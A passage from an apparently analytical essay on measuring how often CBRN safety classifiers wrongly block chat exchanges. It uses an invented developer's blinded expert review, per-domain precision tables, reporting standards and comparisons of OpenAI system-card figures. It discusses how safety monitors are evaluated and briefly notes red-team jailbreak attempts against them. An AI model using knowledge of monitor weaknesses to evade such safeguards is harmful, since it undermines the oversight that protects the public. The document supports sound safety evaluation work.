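where the variance of each measured share *x* from *n* items is *x*(1 − *x*)/*n*. This gives a 95% interval of 70% to 82% for long-run precision. For last month's flags alone, all of which the experts read, it is 72% to 80%. The harmful controls contribute about five times as much uncertainty as the benign ones, because most of the flags are harmful. A developer that expects mostly wrong flags should spend more of its budget on benign controls.

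The calculation treats flags as independent, which is nearly true here because the 400 flags come from 350 users. If they had come from 40 users with ten flags each and a within-user correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to 69–84%.

A more serious weakness is that the controls may be easier to recognise as benign than the classifier's real mistakes. If the experts recognise only 80% of the benign flags, rather than 92%, the corrected precision falls to 72%. This problem can't be detected with a formula, so the developer should describe how it chose the controls.

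The controls also help to check a count of zero rejected flags. Experts who recognise 96% of harmful items should reject about 16 of 400 flags even if the classifier is perfect. If they rejected none, the formula would give an impossible precision of 105%. The chance of that happening would be about one in 12 million, assuming their mistakes were independent. Far more likely, the experts could tell the flags from the controls and treated them differently.

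### Undecided flags and separate domains

The experts called 88 of the 100 unconfirmed flags benign and left the other 12 undecided. The estimate of 76% counts all 12 as benign. Counting them as harmful raises the corrected precision to 80%, so the developer should give both figures.

The overall figure also does not show the large differences between subjects. The last column of this table gives the figure for each subject after the same correction, assuming that the experts are equally accurate in all of them.

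| Domain | Flags | Confirmed | Corrected precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 280 | 231 | 85% | 78% to 91% |
| Chemical | 90 | 60 | 67% | 55% to 78% |
| Nuclear and radiological | 30 | 9 | 25% | 6% to 44% |
| All | 400 | 300 | 76% | 70% to 82% |

A team that used the overall precision to decide how quickly to restrict accounts would wrongly treat a nuclear flag as probably correct. The interval for the precision of nuclear flags is wide, but even its upper end is below 50%.

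### The false-positive rate and the missed exchanges

About 95 wrong flags among nearly 10 million benign exchanges is a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, with an interval from about 1 in 140,000 to 1 in 84,000. Before the experts reviewed any flags, the flag rate already showed that the false-positive rate could be no higher than about 1 in 25,000, so their review lowered the figure only by a factor of four.

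The near-threshold exchanges show some of what the classifier missed. Suppose the 400 are a random sample of the 2,000 that scored just below the threshold, and the experts call 60 of them (15%) harmful. The correction lowers that rate to about 8%, or about 160 missed exchanges among the 2,000, with an interval of about 20 to 300. The interval is wide because most of these exchanges are benign, and the experts' mistakes on benign exchanges could account for anywhere from a few of the 60 to nearly all of them.

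The developer also draws a random sample of 3,000 unflagged exchanges, and the experts find none harmful. By the rule of three, up to one in 1,000 unflagged exchanges could still be harmful, or about 10,000 in the month. The classifier caught 305 harmful exchanges, so its recall could be as low as 3%, but it could also be many times higher.

The 92% accuracy on benign controls doesn't apply to this random sample. If it did, the experts would have called about 240 of the 3,000 exchanges harmful. The controls were borderline science, while most random traffic is easy to recognise as harmless.

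Showing a recall of at least 50% this way would require reviewing nearly 100,000 random exchanges and finding no harmful ones. A developer that can't review that many should report recall as unknown. It can still report the share of known attacks that the classifier catches, if it makes clear that this is a different measurement.

### If staff had read only twenty flags

Suppose the developer had instead asked two members of the classifier team to read 20 random flags, and both knew that the classifier had flagged them. About five of the 20 would be benign. Whether the staff reported any false positives would depend mainly on how often they deferred to the classifier. The table assumes that they never reject a flag on harmful content.

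| Benign flags wrongly confirmed | Chance of reporting no false positives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 8%, as for the blinded experts | 0.7% |
| 69%, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues | 22% |
| 90% | 62% |

In the last row, the developer would more likely than not report finding no false positives, although nearly a quarter of its flags were wrong. A confidence interval would make the claim look more careful without fixing it, because zero errors in 20 gives a lower limit of 86% on precision, well above the true 76%. Without controls, nobody could tell from the results which row of the table applied.

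### Cost, privacy and hazardous text

At two minutes per item, two experts need about 67 hours in total to label the 1,000 items. The random sample takes another 100 hours if one expert reads each exchange and passes doubtful ones to a second. At an assumed $150 an hour, the whole study costs about $25,000. Most of that pays for the random sample, which barely reduces the uncertainty about recall. A developer that only wants to know its classifier's precision can leave out the random sample.

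The random sample also intrudes more on privacy. A flag gives the developer some reason to read a conversation, but the 3,000 people in the random sample did nothing to attract attention. Removing names helps, although a description of an unpublished experiment can still identify a laboratory.

Reviewers can't see some conversations at all. OpenAI has agreed with some business customers to screen their models' output for biological and chemical dangers but not to keep it. Suppose 100 of the invented service's 400 flags came from customers like these, and the experts found a precision of 76% among the other 300. Precision over all 400 could be anywhere from 57% to 82%. It would be unwise to assume that the missing flags resemble the rest, because a customer with such an agreement may well be a drug company whose ordinary work triggers the classifier.

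Reviewing also collects dangerous text in one place, since the confirmed flags and the 100 harmful controls are the kind of material the classifier is meant to block. The developer can keep this text on its own systems, delete what it no longer needs, and give chemists only the chemical items and virologists only the biological ones. It should think carefully before letting a model finish blocked answers for reviewers to judge, since this creates new hazardous text. Each restriction means fewer people can check the labels, so the developer has to balance security against independent checking.

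### What a language model can label

Experts can label 400 flags themselves. A service with 40,000 flags a month might want a language model to label most of them. It doesn't have to trust the model completely, as long as experts also label a random sample of the same flags.

Suppose the model classifies 85% of the 40,000 flags as harmful. Blinded experts label a random 1,000 of them and find 76% harmful, while the model classifies 85% of the same 1,000 as harmful. The model's figure is nine points too high, so subtracting nine points from its 85% for all 40,000 gives a combined estimate of 76%. This estimate is more precise when the model and the experts disagree on fewer individual flags. If they disagree on 13%, it is about as precise as an estimate from 1,500 expert labels alone. A nine-point gap means they must disagree on at least 9%, and at that minimum the combined estimate is about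 as precise as one from 2,200 expert labels. It still needs the Rogan–Gladen correction for the experts' own mistakes.

A raw agreement figure isn't enough to justify using the model by itself. To measure how often GPT-5 made false claims, OpenAI used a language model as the grader and found that it agreed with human graders on 75% of claims. Staff then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be true, but this is discrepant analysis again, which can't reveal mistakes that the people and the grader share. For the invented service, 75% agreement wouldn't even show that a model can tell harmful flags from harmless ones, because the experts confirmed 75% of the flags and a program that labelled every flag harmful would agree with them just as often.

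Shared mistakes are particularly likely when the labelling model resembles the classifier. OpenAI's second-stage monitor is a reasoning model that applies a written list of threats. A similar model labelling the monitor's flags with the same list would probably repeat many of the monitor's misreadings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 explains that the company trains the main model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together. A labelling model needs the same kind of separation. It should come from a different developer if possible, and its input shouldn't reveal whether the classifier flagged the content.

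Language models are most useful when the decision is easy or when nobody would otherwise review the text. They can sort flags by subject, remove personal details, and search large amounts of unflagged traffic for exchanges that experts should read. They are less suitable for deciding whether a borderline answer would materially help someone, because experts find this difficult and the model's errors are hard to check. A commercial model may also be unable to perform these tasks if its provider's filter blocks the text.

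### What a report should state

A reader needs the following information to interpret a figure for false positives. The right-hand column shows how the invented developer could supply it.

| Information | In the invented study |
|---|---|
| Period and traffic | One month, 10 million exchanges on the public chat service |
| Stage measured | Blocks that users experienced, before any later check |
| Counts | 400 flags from 350 users, all read; 300 confirmed, 88 benign, 12 undecided |
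| Labelling rule | Full text of the material-help rule, fixed before the review |
| Reviewers | One in-house specialist and one paid outside scientist, neither of whom built the classifier |
| Blinding | Flags hidden and mixed with 400 near-threshold exchanges and 200 controls |
| Reviewers' accuracy | 96 of 100 harmful and 92 of 100 benign controls recognised |
| Undecidable items | Precision is 76% if they count as benign and 80% if they count as harmful |
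| Results with intervals | Precision 76% (70% to 82%); false-positive rate about 1 in 100,000; recall unknown |
| Results by domain | Biological 85%, chemical 67%, nuclear and radiological 25% |

The stage at which a false positive is counted needs particular care in newer systems. For two of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI uses classifiers that examine patterns in the model's internal computations while it writes. When a classifier flags an answer, the answer pauses for a separate check of whether the content is harmful, and resumes if it passes. A mistaken flag therefore causes only a short delay unless the second check is also wrong, in which case the user loses the answer. A single figure for the whole GPT-5.6 family would also combine models with different safeguards.

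Now take the sentence that the developer might have published after its staff read 20 flags:

> Experts reviewed conversations flagged by our CBRN classifier and found no false positives.

Every word of it could be true. A corrected version would read:

> Two members of the classifier team read 20 of the 400 exchanges that the classifier blocked last month. They knew the classifier had blocked these exchanges, and they rejected none of the blocks. We did not test how often they would notice a mistaken block, so we cannot estimate the classifier's precision from this review.

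After the full study, the developer could make a much more useful statement:

> Our classifier blocked 400 of 10 million exchanges last month. Two experts, who could not see which exchanges it had blocked, judged 300 of the 400 harmful under our published rule. After correcting for the experts' measured errors, we estimate that 76% of blocks were right (95% interval 70% to 82%) and that the classifier blocked about 1 in 100,000 benign exchanges. Only about a quarter of nuclear and radiological blocks were right. We do not know what share of harmful exchanges the classifier missed.

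The longer statement makes the classifier look worse than the original sentence did, but a university could use it to estimate how many of its staff's requests would fail, and the developer would know to work on the nuclear rules first.

### Existing reporting standards

Medicine has had a reporting standard for this kind of study since 2003. STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist for studies that compare a medical test with the best available diagnosis. Under the 2015 version, which has 30 items, researchers should report how they handled unclear results, how they chose the sample size, how precise their estimates are, and whether the people making the final diagnosis knew the test result. They should also include a diagram of how patients moved through the study and a table of test results against diagnoses.

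Most of STARD applies to a CBRN classifier if you replace "patient" with "exchange". The diagram would have shown the filters that can remove false positives before an expert sees them. The table is harder to fill in, because a developer that reads only flags has no counts for the unflagged exchanges. STARD also relies on doctors broadly agreeing on what the disease is. Developers can't rely on similar agreement about what counts as a true positive, so a developer has to publish its labelling rule before anyone can interpret the table.

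The nearest equivalent for AI is the reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which was developed with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, but not tests of classifiers. Its 28 criteria concern how well a developer reports a test rather than how good the test is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) also covers evaluations of a model's biological capabilities.

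Much of STREAM applies to flag review. A report should give the number of items, describe the graders and how closely they agreed, and include a measure of uncertainty. If a model did the grading, the report should identify it and state whether the developer compared its grades with people's. Under STREAM, developers should also state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they committed to this beforehand. The invented developer could have announced in advance that it would revise the classifier if precision in any domain was below 50%, and the nuclear result would then have required a revision. The summary checklist has no separate item for blinding or for how a developer selected items from live traffic, so a version for classifiers would need to add both.

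Experience with STREAM suggests that a checklist would reveal gaps in reporting. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. They failed to meet the same seven criteria, which include giving an example question and stating concretely what would disprove the conclusions. Other omissions differed by developer. On one virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

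A change in the labelling rule can hide a change in a classifier's precision. Reed and colleagues show that an easier format of the virology test similarly hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI's report used a version with one correct choice per question, and both models scored 59%. When the test's makers required models to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

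In 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper makes seven recommendations, which represent its authors' views and not the organisation's. One is that developers should test safeguards on shared benchmarks and give results for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on benign prompts. Another is that they should report separately on each major way of offering a model, since vetted scientists and the general public may get different safeguards.

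If developers followed these recommendations, outsiders could compare how often different companies block the same harmless requests, but they still wouldn't know what share of live flags are correct. According to the proposal, current evaluations mostly examine safeguards in the model itself and neglect monitoring after release. Flag review is part of that monitoring, so the shared benchmark and the reporting list above complement each other.

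### Four OpenAI system cards

OpenAI's system cards show how much the reported figures can vary even within one company.

| System card | Figures on wrongly blocked biology requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Precision of 0.737 for the topic classifier and 0.647 for the reasoning monitor |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | None in the section on biological safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | None alongside the monitor's recall; the main model alone answered 98.9% of benign requests |
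| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 95.3% of benign requests allowed in an outside test of the safeguarded model; the main model alone answered 97.8% |

The GPT-5 card is the most informative about the classifiers' precision, but its figures come from tests for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, which used the same monitoring models. OpenAI reported the figures without an interval or the number of test items. The biological section of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card describes how experts tried to get past the safeguards and reports that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had found, which is evidence about recall on known attacks.

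For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the harmful biology in a test set. The set combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations identified by its investigators, and synthetic examples, and specialists checked the labels. OpenAI gives no precision or false-positive rate with that figure, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests the system would have stopped to achieve it. OpenAI also says the reasoning monitor performs about as well as GPT-5.5's, but the biological section of the GPT-5.5 card doesn't include that monitor's results.

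The figures of 98.9% and 97.8% come from tests of how often the main model declines benign requests on its own, with no monitor involved, so they aren't results about classifiers. The outside test of Astra comes closer to what users experience. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran *BioTIER* on a version with safeguards. OpenAI reports that this version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign requests it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Reporting both numbers lets readers weigh the extra protection against the increase in benign requests refused. The test counted evasive answers as refusals and covered the model and safeguards together, so it can't show how many of the refusals came from a classifier.

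When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may examine it with further automated review and, in certain cases, by hand. A precision figure based on those manual reviews would describe accounts already selected by several filters, not the blocks that ordinary users encounter.

Anthropic's figures from earlier sections have a similar gap, because none of them gives the precision of live flags. The company has published a count of zero false positives on synthetic nuclear prompts, refusal rates on live traffic and an 85% reduction in switches to a weaker model. Reed and colleagues compared only tests of capabilities, so their comparison doesn't show whether Google DeepMind reports on its classifiers any better.

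### Why developers withhold details

OpenAI's main explanation is security. The safeguards sections of its cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and Astra summarize longer internal reports, which contain "information potentially useful to attackers". The company also keeps its detailed threat scenarios private because they could give people dangerous ideas, though it has shared them with selected outside experts.

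This is a good reason to withhold thresholds, the exact wording of some rules and examples of harmful requests that nearly got through, but a weak reason to withhold precision, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that 24% of flags are wrong or that two blinded experts labelled them. Recall is more sensitive, because a low figure for one subject shows an attacker where to try, yet OpenAI published recall for GPT-5.6 without precision. Results by domain need more thought, since low precision for nuclear flags might suggest that the classifier relies on crude keywords. A developer worried about this could publish overall precision and give the breakdown to an outside body.

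Developers also face less principled pressures. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies usually prepare model reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams contributing. A developer may also fear that readers will misunderstand a bad-looking number. OpenAI warns that the error rates in some of its Astra tests don't represent normal traffic, because it built those tests from difficult cases. A precision of 65% on such a test could easily lead to a headline that a third of all blocks are wrong. Publishing the test figure alongside one from live traffic would address that risk better than publishing neither.

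McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show any details that are actually dangerous to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. In the invented study, the third party could read the full labelling rule, inspect a random sample of flags and controls, and confirm that the experts couldn't see which exchanges the classifier had flagged. The public report would then omit the hazardous text but keep all the counts.
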